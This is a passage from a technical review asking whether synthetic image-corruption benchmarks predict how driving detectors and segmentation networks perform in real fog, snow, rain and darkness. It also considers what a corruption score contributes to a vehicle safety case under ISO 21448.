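|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3DCC | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| After Effects focus blur | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| OASIS, natural photographs | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Adding 3D corruptions to the training lowered the error by 9% on 3DCC and by 24% on the After Effects images. The After Effects images contain only focus blur, which the network had trained on. The largest improvement therefore shows that the network learned to handle focus blur from a different program, which is useful, but it doesn't show general robustness. The 3DCC average combines all three training types with untrained ones, such as fog and video compression. Separate results for the untrained types would be more informative.

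On OASIS, the only one of the four tests made of ordinary photographs without added damage, the error rose from 23.67 to 24.65. Kar and colleagues warn that results on OASIS sometimes vary a lot because its ground truth is sparse. The dataset gives correct answers for only some points in an image, so errors at a few points can noticeably shift the average. The rise may therefore mean nothing, and the earlier fall from 24.42 to 23.67 is weak evidence that training on 2D corruptions helped.

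Kar and colleagues interpret the OASIS results as showing that robustness improved without a loss on clean natural images. The numbers are also compatible with a small loss, and repeated training runs could show whether there was one. The researchers also show sharper predictions on their own photographs and on YouTube videos, but they report no measured errors for these examples.

### Train-test overlap in 2026

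Three papers from 2026 handle the test corruptions quite differently, so equally large gains in their results tables don't mean the same thing.

#### Training on the whole list

*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* presents RoboDistill, a fusion detector whose image encoder comes from Segment Anything (SAM). Before training the detector, the researchers adapt this encoder to driving. They corrupt driving images, hide three quarters of each one, and train the encoder to help reconstruct the clean original. The corruptions include all 27 types from the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, at all five severity levels.

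RoboDistill's encoder trains on the same 27 corruption types used to test the detector, but the paper calls these types "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike the training data. The benchmark's other detectors trained only on clean data. In simulated snow on nuScenes-C, RoboDistill's camera-only version has an mAP of 51.0 and BEVFormer has 5.7, but only RoboDistill's encoder had trained on that type of snow.

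The paper also compares this pretraining with an ordinary SAM encoder. In KITTI-C's rain, the pretraining raised AP for cars from 56.8 to 86.8. Most of that gain probably came from practice on corrupted images. Seeing more driving images could explain some of it, but that should also help on clean images, where AP rose only from 87.0 to 88.1. The gain was smaller elsewhere, such as 2.6 points for rain on nuScenes-C. To measure general robustness, the researchers could leave some corruption types out of pretraining and test on those.

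#### Training on half the list

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does hold some corruption types out of training. RESBev is an add-on for detectors that build a bird's-eye view from camera images. It predicts the current view from the previous one and the car's own movement, then corrects this prediction with the current images. Training uses fog, brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks. The held-out types are snow, darkness, camera crash, noise and a third adversarial attack.

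The table gives the IoU for vehicles on the bird's-eye map, averaged over three severity levels.

| Model | Clean, without RESBev | Trained types, without → with | Held-out types, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

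The gains on held-out types are as large as those on trained types, but most of the held-out types closely resemble one used in training. Brightness and darkness both multiply the pixel values, by more than 1 and less than 1 respectively. Lost frames and camera crash both remove the current images from some of the six cameras. Fog and snow both reduce contrast, and all three attacks make small changes designed to mislead the network. Only noise lacks an obvious counterpart, and LSS improved on noise too, from 8.6 to 28.3.

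RESBev's use of the previous view offers a better explanation than similarity. When Zhuo and colleagues removed the correction step, so that the system ignored the current images, LSS still scored 26.7 on the trained types, against 29.0 for the full system. If most of the result comes from the previous view, the kind of damage in the current images matters little. This is consistent with the full system's scores, which are between 28.3 and 28.4 for eight of the ten types.

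This is a real form of robustness, but it has a weakness that no list of corruptions would reveal. As Zhuo and colleagues note, the prediction can't account for a car that suddenly drives into the scene. Such a car covers few pixels, so missing it would barely lower the average IoU. Testing on objects that first appear while the images are corrupted would show how serious this weakness is.

#### Testing on several families

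Yang and colleagues test one training method on several sets of corruptions, which shows how far its gains carry over. Early in training, the method keeps the half of the network's first-stage filters whose responses change least between clean and corrupted images, and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of the ones it kept.

The table summarises the change in mCE for 11 classifiers, calculated from the published scores. A negative change is an improvement.

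| Test | Average change in mCE | Classifiers that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | −3.7 | 0 of 11 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | −1.7 | 0 of 11 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | −1.1 | 4 of 11 |

On average, less than half of the improvement on ImageNet-C carried over to the 3D corruptions, and less than a third to the dissimilar ones. A ResNet-50 that already used AugMix improved from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C (lower is better) but got slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4. Exceptions included ConvNeXt, which gained about equally on both, and VGG19, which gained more on the dissimilar corruptions.

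So ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC give similar overall rankings of these classifiers but different estimates of how much this change to training helped.

For driving segmentation, Yang and colleagues report scores on Cityscapes-C and the real driving images of ACDC. Across the six networks tested on both, their method raised mIoU by about 4 points on the synthetic corruptions and by less than 1 point on the real images. Mask2Former gained 6.3 points on Cityscapes-C and lost 0.2 on ACDC. GCNet was the exception, gaining 3.5 points on Cityscapes-C and 3.8 on ACDC. All six networks lost between 0.3 and 2 points on clean Cityscapes images.

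### Training for known conditions

Training on corruptions still makes sense for a vehicle designer, who needs a detector that works. The rule against it is there to keep the benchmark score a valid measurement. If a car will drive in fog, leaving fog out of the training data would make its detector worse in fog.

There is evidence that such training can help in real conditions. Training on the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes improved segmentation in real fog. For detection, Michaelis and colleagues cite work by Volk and colleagues, who reported better performance in real rain after adding synthetic rain to the training images. Kar and colleagues likewise argue that their 3D corruptions are sensible training material because they are more likely to occur in practice.

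A designer may also be able to train a model for many conditions at once, such as fog, rain, noise and blur, without losing much performance on any of them. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many unrelated augmentations raised the error much less than adding a few relevant ones lowered it. Broad schemes such as AugMix and DeepAugment also carried over better to the dissimilar corruptions than Patch Gaussian, which uses only noise.

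Training on a corruption changes what a test score on that corruption means. If a detector was trained on simulated fog, a good score on fog from the same program shows only that it has learned that program's fog. Testing with a different simulator, or with real fog, would show whether it has learned more. Measuring general robustness also requires a separate score on corruptions unlike any in training. Mintun and colleagues compare this to holding back images for the final test in ordinary machine learning. They argue that, with only 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, holding back some types matters just as much.

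Their distance measure could help choose which corruption types to hold out of training. It is harder to use it to check whether simulated fog resembles real fog, because it compares the same image with and without the corruption, and photographs of real fog rarely have a matching photograph of the same scene in clear weather.

The designer's list of known conditions will also be incomplete. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a driving system that handles the common benchmark corruptions well but fails in glare.

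## Do synthetic corruption scores predict performance in real bad weather?

Synthetic corruption scores predict how models rank in real bad weather better than they predict how much performance each model loses. Most of the evidence comes from segmentation. The few direct comparisons for detectors and lidar are small and partly contradict each other.

### A detector in rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues ran the earliest of these checks in the study that introduced the detection benchmark. They used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos recorded in varied weather and at different times of day. They trained Faster R-CNN only on images tagged "clear", then tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. They kept the sets equal because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. In a separate experiment, they trained the detector on daytime images and tested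 it on nighttime ones.

The detector kept 99.3% of its clear-weather AP in rain and 84.9% in snow. The day-trained detector kept 71.7% at night. On Cityscapes-C, the same design had an rPC of only 33.4%, so the benchmark seems to exaggerate the danger greatly. But there are several reasons why these percentages can't be compared directly:

- BDD100K and Cityscapes have different streets and cameras, and the detector trained separately on each.
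- Images tagged "rainy" often show only a wet road, as Michaelis and colleagues point out.
- Cityscapes-C includes heavy pixel noise that no weather produces.
- A corruption test uses the same photographs before and after the damage. The rainy and clear images in BDD100K show different places and traffic, so an easier set of rainy scenes could hide a real loss.

Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds distance-based fog to Cityscapes images. This is a closer comparison because it uses the same detector and underlying dataset as Cityscapes-C. Faster R-CNN kept 83% of its clean AP at a visibility of 600 metres, 69% at 300 metres and 51% at 150 metres. Even the thickest fog reduced AP less than the average Cityscapes-C corruption did. They count this as a test of real-world distortion, but the fog is simulated, and they couldn't check it against real fog because the BDD100K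 validation set has only 13 foggy images.

### Did the gains from stylized training carry over?

Michaelis and colleagues repeated these tests with models trained on stylized images. The table shows AP for all three kinds of training and the gain from adding stylized copies to the original images.

| Test images | Original | Stylized only | Both | Gain from adding stylized copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
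| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| BDD100K, rainy | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| BDD100K, snowy | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 600 m | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 | 2.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 300 m | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 | 4.8 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, 150 m | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| Cityscapes-C | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 5.0 |

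Adding stylized copies to the training data helped in every adverse condition, and it helped more where the original detector had lost more. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that performance on synthetic and natural corruptions is connected, and the direction of the effect supports them. However, the gains on real images were between 0.4 and 1.0 points, compared with 5.0 on Cityscapes-C, and the study has no error bars to show whether a gain of 0.4 points is more than chance.

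Part of this difference arises because the detector lost fewer points in real conditions, so it had fewer to regain. On Cityscapes-C, it lost 24.2 points, and the stylized copies restored about a fifth of them. At night it lost 8.5 points and regained about an eighth, and in snow it regained about a seventh of its loss. As a share of the loss, the benefit was smaller on real images than on Cityscapes-C, but the gap was narrower than the raw gains suggest.

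Cityscapes-C is a worse predictor for the detector in the "stylized only" column. That detector beat the one trained on original images by 2.5 points on Cityscapes-C, but was 4.7 to 6.6 points worse in real rain, snow and darkness. A developer choosing between the two by their Cityscapes-C scores would have picked the wrong one for all three real conditions. The results on Foggy Cityscapes suggest why. The detector trained on original images was better in light fog, and stylized training alone overtook it only in the thickest fog. Stylized training lowers accuracy on clean images, so it helps only when the damage is severe. A benchmark with much stronger damage than the weather on the road will favour such methods too much.

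### Do segmentation networks keep their ranking in real weather?

To test whether a benchmark ranks models correctly in general, researchers need to compare synthetic and real scores across many models, not just three versions of one detector. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues made this comparison for driving segmentation.

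Their real images came from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains street scenes similar to those in Cityscapes, recorded in fog, rain and snow, and at night. They measured the mIoU of networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, first on ACDC and then on the Cityscapes validation images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3. They chose severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

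The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to several versions of InternImage. It doesn't give the number of points in its correlation plots, and some combinations may appear twice because the researchers evaluated them at two image crop sizes.

#### How strong are the correlations?

The results are Pearson correlations ($r$) between synthetic and real scores. A value of 1 means the real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the synthetic scores, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit accounts for.

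The last two columns of the table are calculations from the published values of $r$. The plausible range is a 95% confidence interval, assuming 26 independent networks. The final column estimates how often the synthetic test would pick the better of two randomly chosen networks. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, this probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

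| Synthetic test | Real images | $r$ | Variation explained | Plausible range of $r$ | Better network picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

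The mean over all corruptions is clearly better than a coin toss at picking the better of two networks, but it would still be wrong for almost one pair in four, compared with one in two for the coin toss. Synthetic fog and brightness are little better than a coin toss, and with only 26 networks, their correlations could be zero.

The true ranges are probably wider, because related networks tend to have similar scores and so provide less information than unrelated ones. Six of the 26 combinations are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage.

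The correlation with ACDC also holds for metrics other than mIoU. It was between 0.78 and 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and between 0.69 and 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues also tried each network's worst mIoU under any corruption, which correlated slightly better with ACDC than the average across corruptions did.

#### Why brightness says little about night

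The ImageNet-C brightness operator makes a picture lighter, so it doesn't simulate night. Even an operator that darkened the whole picture would miss most of what changes after sunset. Headlamps and street lamps light some parts of the road and leave others black, wet surfaces reflect coloured light, and the camera needs a longer exposure or more amplification, which adds blur or noise.

Real night images are also much harder than synthetic brightness changes. Under brightness changes, the strongest DeepLabv3+ in Kamann and Rother's tests still scored 68.0 mIoU, while six networks tested by Yang and colleagues scored between 5.6 and 25.5 on ACDC's night images. Handling a slightly overexposed street may have little to do with finding a pedestrian in the dark.

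#### Fog, frost and snow

Scores in synthetic fog may correlate weakly with scores in real fog because the operator ignores distance and so tests a different skill. Another possible reason is that models perform too similarly in real fog. The six networks tested by Yang and colleagues scored within 5.6 points of each other in real fog, compared with 13.2 points in snow and 19.9 at night. When models hardly differ on the real test, small chance differences can produce a low correlation even if the simulation is good. If the networks in the larger study were similarly close in fog, its correlation of 0.349 would be weaker evidence that the operator is poor. This explanation doesn't work for brightness, because the networks differ widely at night.

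Scores on synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that networks may respond to the frost overlay much as they do to fog. That is possible, but 15 corruptions and four real conditions make 60 pairs, and some unrelated pairs will match well by chance. The frost result would be more convincing if it also appeared in a new set of networks or in fog from another dataset.

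The synthetic tests predict real performance best for snow, although the artificial snow looks quite unlike the real snow in ACDC. This result may not be specific to snow. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from the same research group, repeats the analysis in an appendix and finds that synthetic snow also correlates strongly with performance on ACDC as a whole. Synthetic snow may measure a general tolerance of clutter and low contrast that helps in several conditions. A full table of all 15 corruptions against all four conditions would show whether synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow better than in darkness or in rain, which none of the 15 simulates.

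Synthetic weather that looks realistic still needs this kind of check. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, calibrates its synthetic rain and snow against labelled photographs of real weather. For each condition, it uses two image statistics that distinguish bad weather from clear weather, and requires every severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This rules out unrealistically strong rain but, as the paper notes, doesn't test whether models rank in the same order in synthetic and real weather. The ACDC study tests the ranking directly and finds that synthetic snow can still be informative when it looks unrealistic.

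#### Is "reliable proxy" a fair conclusion?

Agnihotri and colleagues call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy for real-world conditions and say that researchers don't need to collect images of such conditions in the wild. But they limit the claim to "relative analysis" in a figure caption, and they conclude that synthetic corruptions are not reliable for every type of weather.

When no real test is available, an average over many corruptions is a reasonable first filter for Cityscapes-trained networks. It can't replace fog or night images, because the corruptions meant to simulate those conditions are the ones that failed to predict real performance. The appendix to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* treats even the weak positive correlations as support for using synthetic images, but a correlation that explains only about a tenth of the variation is too weak to justify that. The appendix also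 isn't independent confirmation, since the same group did the same kind of analysis.

### How well do the scores predict the size of the loss?

Correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together, so it can be perfect even if every prediction is wrong by 30 points. The next table compares the score levels by averaging the published results of the six networks that Yang and colleagues tested on both Cityscapes-C and ACDC, before they applied their own training method.

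| Test images | Average mIoU | Share of clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Cityscapes | 78.1 | 100% |
| Cityscapes-C | 35.5 | 45% |
| ACDC, all four conditions | 41.2 | 53% |
| ACDC, fog | 61.4 | 79% |
| ACDC, rain | 47.6 | 61% |
| ACDC, snow | 43.7 | 56% |
| ACDC, night | 12.0 | 15% |

On average, the networks kept 45% of their clean score under synthetic corruption and 53% on ACDC. These averages are close, but the agreement depends on the share of night images in ACDC. Without those images, the networks kept 65%. An engineer who expected a network to keep 45% would greatly underestimate its performance in fog and overestimate it at night, when four of the six networks scored below 10. Predicting the same map for every image would score about as well.

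Some of the loss on ACDC also comes from the change in location and camera. Neither this study nor the correlation study gives a clear-weather score for ACDC's own streets, which would let researchers separate the effect of that change from the effect of weather.

A synthetic corruption can rank models well but misestimate how far their scores drop, or do the reverse. In Kamann and Rother's tests, DeepLabv3+ scored 64.1 in synthetic fog and 18.8 in synthetic snow. Yang and colleagues' version of the network, which had the same clean score of 78.6, scored 63.3 in real fog and 46.0 in real snow. Synthetic fog therefore matched the real drop to within a point, even though it ranks networks poorly. Synthetic snow ranks them well but exaggerated the drop by 27 points. The two versions have different backbones, so the close match for fog may be partly luck, but the backbones are unlikely to explain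 the gap for snow.

### Do better networks simply score higher on everything?

A high correlation between synthetic and real scores could simply reflect overall model quality. A network that segments clean images well will probably do better than a poor network on noisy images, in snow and in almost any other condition. In that case the synthetic test adds nothing, since the clean score alone would give the same ranking.

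This is a serious possibility, because clean and corrupted scores tended to rise together in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*. The correlation study also includes networks from very different generations, so their clean scores probably differ a lot.

A partial correlation would test it. It measures how closely the synthetic score $S$ and the real score $R$ agree after removing what the clean score $C$ predicts about each:

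$$r_{SR\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

The published correlation of 0.759 is $r_{SR}$. If the clean score had a correlation of 0.85 with both of the others, the partial correlation would be only 0.13, and the synthetic test would add almost nothing to the clean one. If those correlations were 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.62, and the synthetic test would be a valuable addition. Agnihotri and colleagues don't give a table of clean scores for their networks, so we can't tell from their paper which case applies.

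#### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced a related measure for image classifiers in 2020, called effective robustness. It is a model's performance on shifted data beyond what its clean score would predict:

$$\rho(f) = R(f) - \beta\big(C(f)\big)$$

Here $R(f)$ is the score of model $f$ on the shifted data, $C(f)$ is its clean score, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many models that gives the expected shifted score for any clean score. A positive value means the model does better on the shifted data than is typical for models with similar clean scores. Unlike rPC, this measure doesn't favor a model just for having a high clean score.

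The six networks from Yang and colleagues have all the scores needed for a rough comparison. The last two columns of the table come from straight-line fits across these networks, one for Cityscapes-C and one for ACDC. Both fits rely on the assumption that the same trained networks produced all three scores.

| Network | Clean | Cityscapes-C | ACDC | Effective robustness, Cityscapes-C | Effective robustness, ACDC |
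|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 79.3 | 40.8 | 47.1 | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| CCNet | 78.9 | 34.0 | 41.5 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 78.6 | 36.2 | 43.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| DANet | 78.0 | 34.5 | 40.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| PSPNet | 77.2 | 34.3 | 39.2 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| GCNet | 76.8 | 33.1 | 36.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

For example, CCNet has a clean score of 78.9, for which the fitted line predicts a score of 43.8 on ACDC. It scored 41.5, so its effective robustness is −2.3.

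In this small group of models, the clean score alone predicts performance on ACDC almost as well as Cityscapes-C does, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.92. Cityscapes-C still adds information about real weather, since its partial correlation with ACDC, controlling for the clean score, is 0.95. For example, it correctly shows that CCNet, which has the second-best clean score, is less robust than that score suggests, and that Mask2Former is more robust than its clean score suggests.

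This is weak evidence against the most damaging objection to the proxy claim. Six networks are very few for fitting a line and judging deviations from it, and the pattern depends mostly on Mask2Former and CCNet. The clean scores also span only 2.5 points. Repeating the calculation on the 26 networks in the correlation study would be a much better test and would require only their clean scores.

#### Comparing networks and improving them

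In the same data, however, gains on Cityscapes-C from Yang and colleagues' training method did not predict gains on ACDC. The correlation between the two gains across the six networks is −0.38, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few networks.

The averages also hide large differences between conditions in ACDC. CCNet's overall score fell by only 0.3 points, but it gained 5.2 points at night and lost 5.4 in rain. Mask2Former improved slightly in fog and snow and got worse at night and in rain. A developer could not have predicted these trade-offs from the Cityscapes-C average.

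So a synthetic score may reflect real differences between existing networks but still be a poor measure of progress from a new training method. This may be because differences between architectures affect many abilities at once, while a training method can have a narrower effect.

The detection result was more encouraging. Yang and colleagues also used DWD, a benchmark they describe as real-world adverse weather. Their method raised Faster R-CNN's AP by 1.6 points in DWD's rainy night scenes and 0.4 points in its rainy dusk scenes, compared with 0.7 points on COCO-C.

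### What happens to detectors trained only on clear days?

No equivalent of the 26-network comparison exists for detectors. DetecBench's 61 detectors ran only on synthetic corruptions, a limitation its developers acknowledge. Mao questioned in *COCO-O* whether synthetic corruptions approximate real situations, and this doubt is therefore harder to resolve for detection than for segmentation.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports scores in real bad weather but none on synthetic corruptions. The team trained five detectors (three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR) on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested all five on ACDC without further training, measuring AP50 averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

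The largest loss was 62.9%, at night. The Weather Robustness Index divides a detector's average score on ACDC by its clear-weather score, so it is the real-weather counterpart of rPC. DETR had the lowest index, 0.686, meaning every detector kept at least 68.6% of its score on average. That is about twice what Faster R-CNN kept on Cityscapes-C in 2019, although these scores are AP50, which is easier to score highly on than the AP used there.

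In the study by Mahin and colleagues, the clear images and the bad-weather images come from different datasets, so the detectors faced new roads and a new camera as well as new weather. The design therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the environment, although the study describes it as doing so. In the BDD100K test by Michaelis and colleagues, where day and night images came from the same collection, Faster R-CNN lost 28% at night. The change of dataset may explain part of the gap between 28% and 62.9%, but the studies also used different detectors and measures, and their night images may differ in darkness.

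The results for individual classes need similar caution. Mahin and colleagues found that buses were the class most sensitive to the weather and cars the most stable. But the ACDC fog images include only 23 buses, compared with 2,134 cars, and the night images include only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars. Buses count for a quarter of the average score, so if a few unusual buses lowered the AP50 for buses in fog by 20 points, the average would fall by 5 points.

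Small test sets are a common problem in this field. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) also raises this problem, citing Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs that Sakaridis and colleagues collected. A real test with 23 buses may have the right kind of fog and still be too noisy to rank two detectors. Synthetic tests have a practical advantage here because they can reuse thousands of labelled objects in every condition.

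### Do lidar detectors rank the same way in recorded fog?

*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* allows a direct comparison between simulated and real fog for lidar. He, Liu and colleagues tested detectors trained on clear KITTI data in the simulated fog of KITTI-C and, without further training, on 442 samples of real fog from DENSE, a dataset recorded over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty. DiffFusion, their own method, tries to restore the damaged data before detection.

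| Detector | Sensors | KITTI, clear | KITTI-C, simulated fog | DENSE, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 84.4 | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 81.6 | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| DiffFusion | Both | 85.1 | 73.4 | 31.9 |
| PointRCNN | Lidar | 80.6 | 72.1 | 28.6 |
| Part-A² | Lidar | 82.5 | 71.6 | 21.3 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 78.4 | 64.3 | 23.9 |
| Focals Conv | Both | 85.9 | 44.6 | 4.3 |

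Of the seven detectors, PV-RCNN ranked first in KITTI-C's simulated fog but second to last in DENSE's real fog, where it was the worst of the five lidar-only detectors. PointPillars, the weakest lidar-only detector in simulated fog, beat PV-RCNN by 10 points on DENSE. Across the five lidar-only detectors, the correlation between the two fog scores is −0.42.

Focals Conv, which combines camera and lidar, came last in both simulated and real fog, so KITTI-C correctly identified the worst detector. Adding it to the five lidar-only detectors changes the correlation from −0.42 to +0.64. With so few models, one outlier can make a benchmark look either useless or fairly good.

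Among the six detectors other than DiffFusion, those with higher clear KITTI scores tended to score lower on DENSE (correlation −0.81). The detectors that performed best on KITTI may have adapted most closely to its lidar and roads, and so lost the most accuracy when both changed. He and colleagues attribute the drop on DENSE to the difference between synthetic and real fog, but they give no clear-weather DENSE scores. Without them, we can't tell whether PV-RCNN would also do badly on DENSE in clear weather.

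The DENSE fog was also thicker than most of KITTI-C's, limiting visibility to between 20 and 100 metres. KITTI-C scores are averaged over five fog levels, with visibility from 600 down to 50 metres, and only the two thickest fall within the DENSE range. Scores from those two levels would make a fairer comparison. Every detector scored far lower on DENSE even though its IoU threshold for a correct box was 0.5, which is easier to reach than KITTI's usual 0.7 for cars.

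DENSE also includes about 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, an enclosed test site where researchers control the fog. Researchers could record the same cars with the same sensors before and after releasing the fog, so that differences between datasets wouldn't affect the comparison. They could then add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear recordings and check whether it lowers each detector's score as much as the real fog does.

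## What would a corruption score add to a safety case for a vehicle?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For an automated car, it has to cover where and when the car will drive, what could go wrong there and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A corruption score measures how one component, the detector, responds to a fixed list of image changes. It could support one step of the argument, but several other steps are needed to connect a detector's AP to the risk of a crash.

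### What the safety standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, such as a working camera whose software can't find a car in fog. A broken camera cable is a fault, which an older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers. A benchmark that averages scores for camera failures and fog therefore mixes evidence for two different safety arguments.

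Among the causes of danger, ISO (2022) names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input and to diverse environmental conditions, and adds that this is particularly relevant to machine learning. Corruption benchmarks address the same problem. But ISO 21448 places it in a longer argument that depends on four defined terms:

- The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, for example motorways in daylight with at least 150 metres of visibility.
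- A triggering condition is something in a driving situation that sets off a dangerous reaction, such as low sun behind a stopped lorry.
- An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable. ISO's example is one accident per a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.
- A validation target is a test result that would support the claim that the system meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a set number of hours without dangerous behaviour.

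Nobody has established an acceptance criterion for corruption scores, such as an mPC above which a car is safe enough. The same score could be adequate for a slow shuttle but not for a car on a motorway.

ISO also distinguishes a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which links several scenes over time. A corrupted photograph is at most a scene. If a detector misses a person in it, ISO would call the miss an output insufficiency, which may contribute to dangerous vehicle behaviour, alone or together with other weaknesses.

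Examples of test evidence in ISO 21448 include simulation, test-track driving, long-term vehicle tests and the injection of potential triggering conditions. Adding artificial fog to the camera feed of a running system would be one way to inject such a condition. The standard has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning, actuation (steering and braking) and the integrated system, and a detector's corruption score could contribute only to the sensing clause.

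The newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Like ISO 21448, it treats the component and the full system separately, with one subclause on testing the AI component and another on validating the safety of the AI system. ISO plans to revise both documents.

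### Equal weights and real exposure

mPC weights its 75 pairs of corruption and severity level equally, so the four weather types make up 27% of the score and the three noise types 20%, regardless of where the car drives. Uncorrupted images don't count toward the score.

In an invented example, detector A has an AP of 30 in weather and 10 in noise, and detector B has an AP of 25 in weather and 20 in noise.

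| Weight on weather | Weight on noise | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 28.0 | 24.5 |

With equal weights, B is better by 2.5 points. If 90% of the difficult conditions on the car's routes are weather, A is better by 3.5 points. A overtakes B when weather makes up more than two thirds of the total, so a buyer would need only a rough estimate of exposure to choose between these two detectors. Weather records could supply part of that estimate. Exposure to camera noise is harder to estimate because an engineer would need logs from similar vehicles.

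Weighting by exposure doesn't turn AP into a measure of risk, however. ISO defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it is. A simple version of this for a vehicle is

$$\text{expected harm per hour} = \sum_k p_k\,r_k\,h_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of driving hours spent in condition $k$, $r_k$ is the number of dangerous misses per hour in that condition, and $h_k$ is the average harm from one such miss.

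Suppose a car spends 1% of its time in thick fog and the rest in clear weather. Its detector has an AP of 40 in clear weather and 20 in fog, which gives an exposure-weighted AP of 39.8. If the detector detected nothing in fog, the weighted AP would fall only to 39.6.

Fog could cause two thirds of a car's dangerous misses even if only 1% of its driving is in fog. If the car has one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours in clear weather and one per 50 hours in fog, then in 10,000 hours of driving it would have about one in clear weather and two in fog. An average AP would hide this because the detector's AP only halves in fog, while its rate of dangerous misses is 200 times higher. The two can change by such different amounts because most of the objects that count towards AP are not in the car's path.

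### What a score from single images leaves out

#### Detection distance

A car has to detect an obstacle early enough to stop. At speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and constant braking $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An automated car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) needs about 65 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared. If its detector first finds a stopped car 80 metres ahead, it can stop in time. If the detector doesn't find the stopped car until it is 50 metres away, the automated car hits it at about 48 km/h.

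AP doesn't show which of these will happen, because it averages over near and far objects. Separate scores for small, medium and large boxes are only a rough substitute for distance, since a nearby child and a distant lorry can fill boxes of the same height. A more useful test would report, for each level of fog, the distance at which the detector first finds an object reliably.

#### Repeated misses

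A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds the person in the next has probably done no harm, because tracking software can bridge the gap. A long run of misses is much more serious. Two detectors could have the same AP and each miss the pedestrian in 30 of 300 frames of the same approach, processed at 10 frames per second. One detector's misses might be spread out evenly, while the other's all fall within a single block of three seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 75 metres.

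Corruption makes long runs of missed detections more likely when its cause persists from frame to frame, as dirt on a lens does. Multiplying the chances of a miss in each frame can then badly underestimate the danger, because it treats the misses as independent. If the chance is 50% per frame, multiplying gives only about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten frames in a ten-frame sequence.

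#### Other sensors

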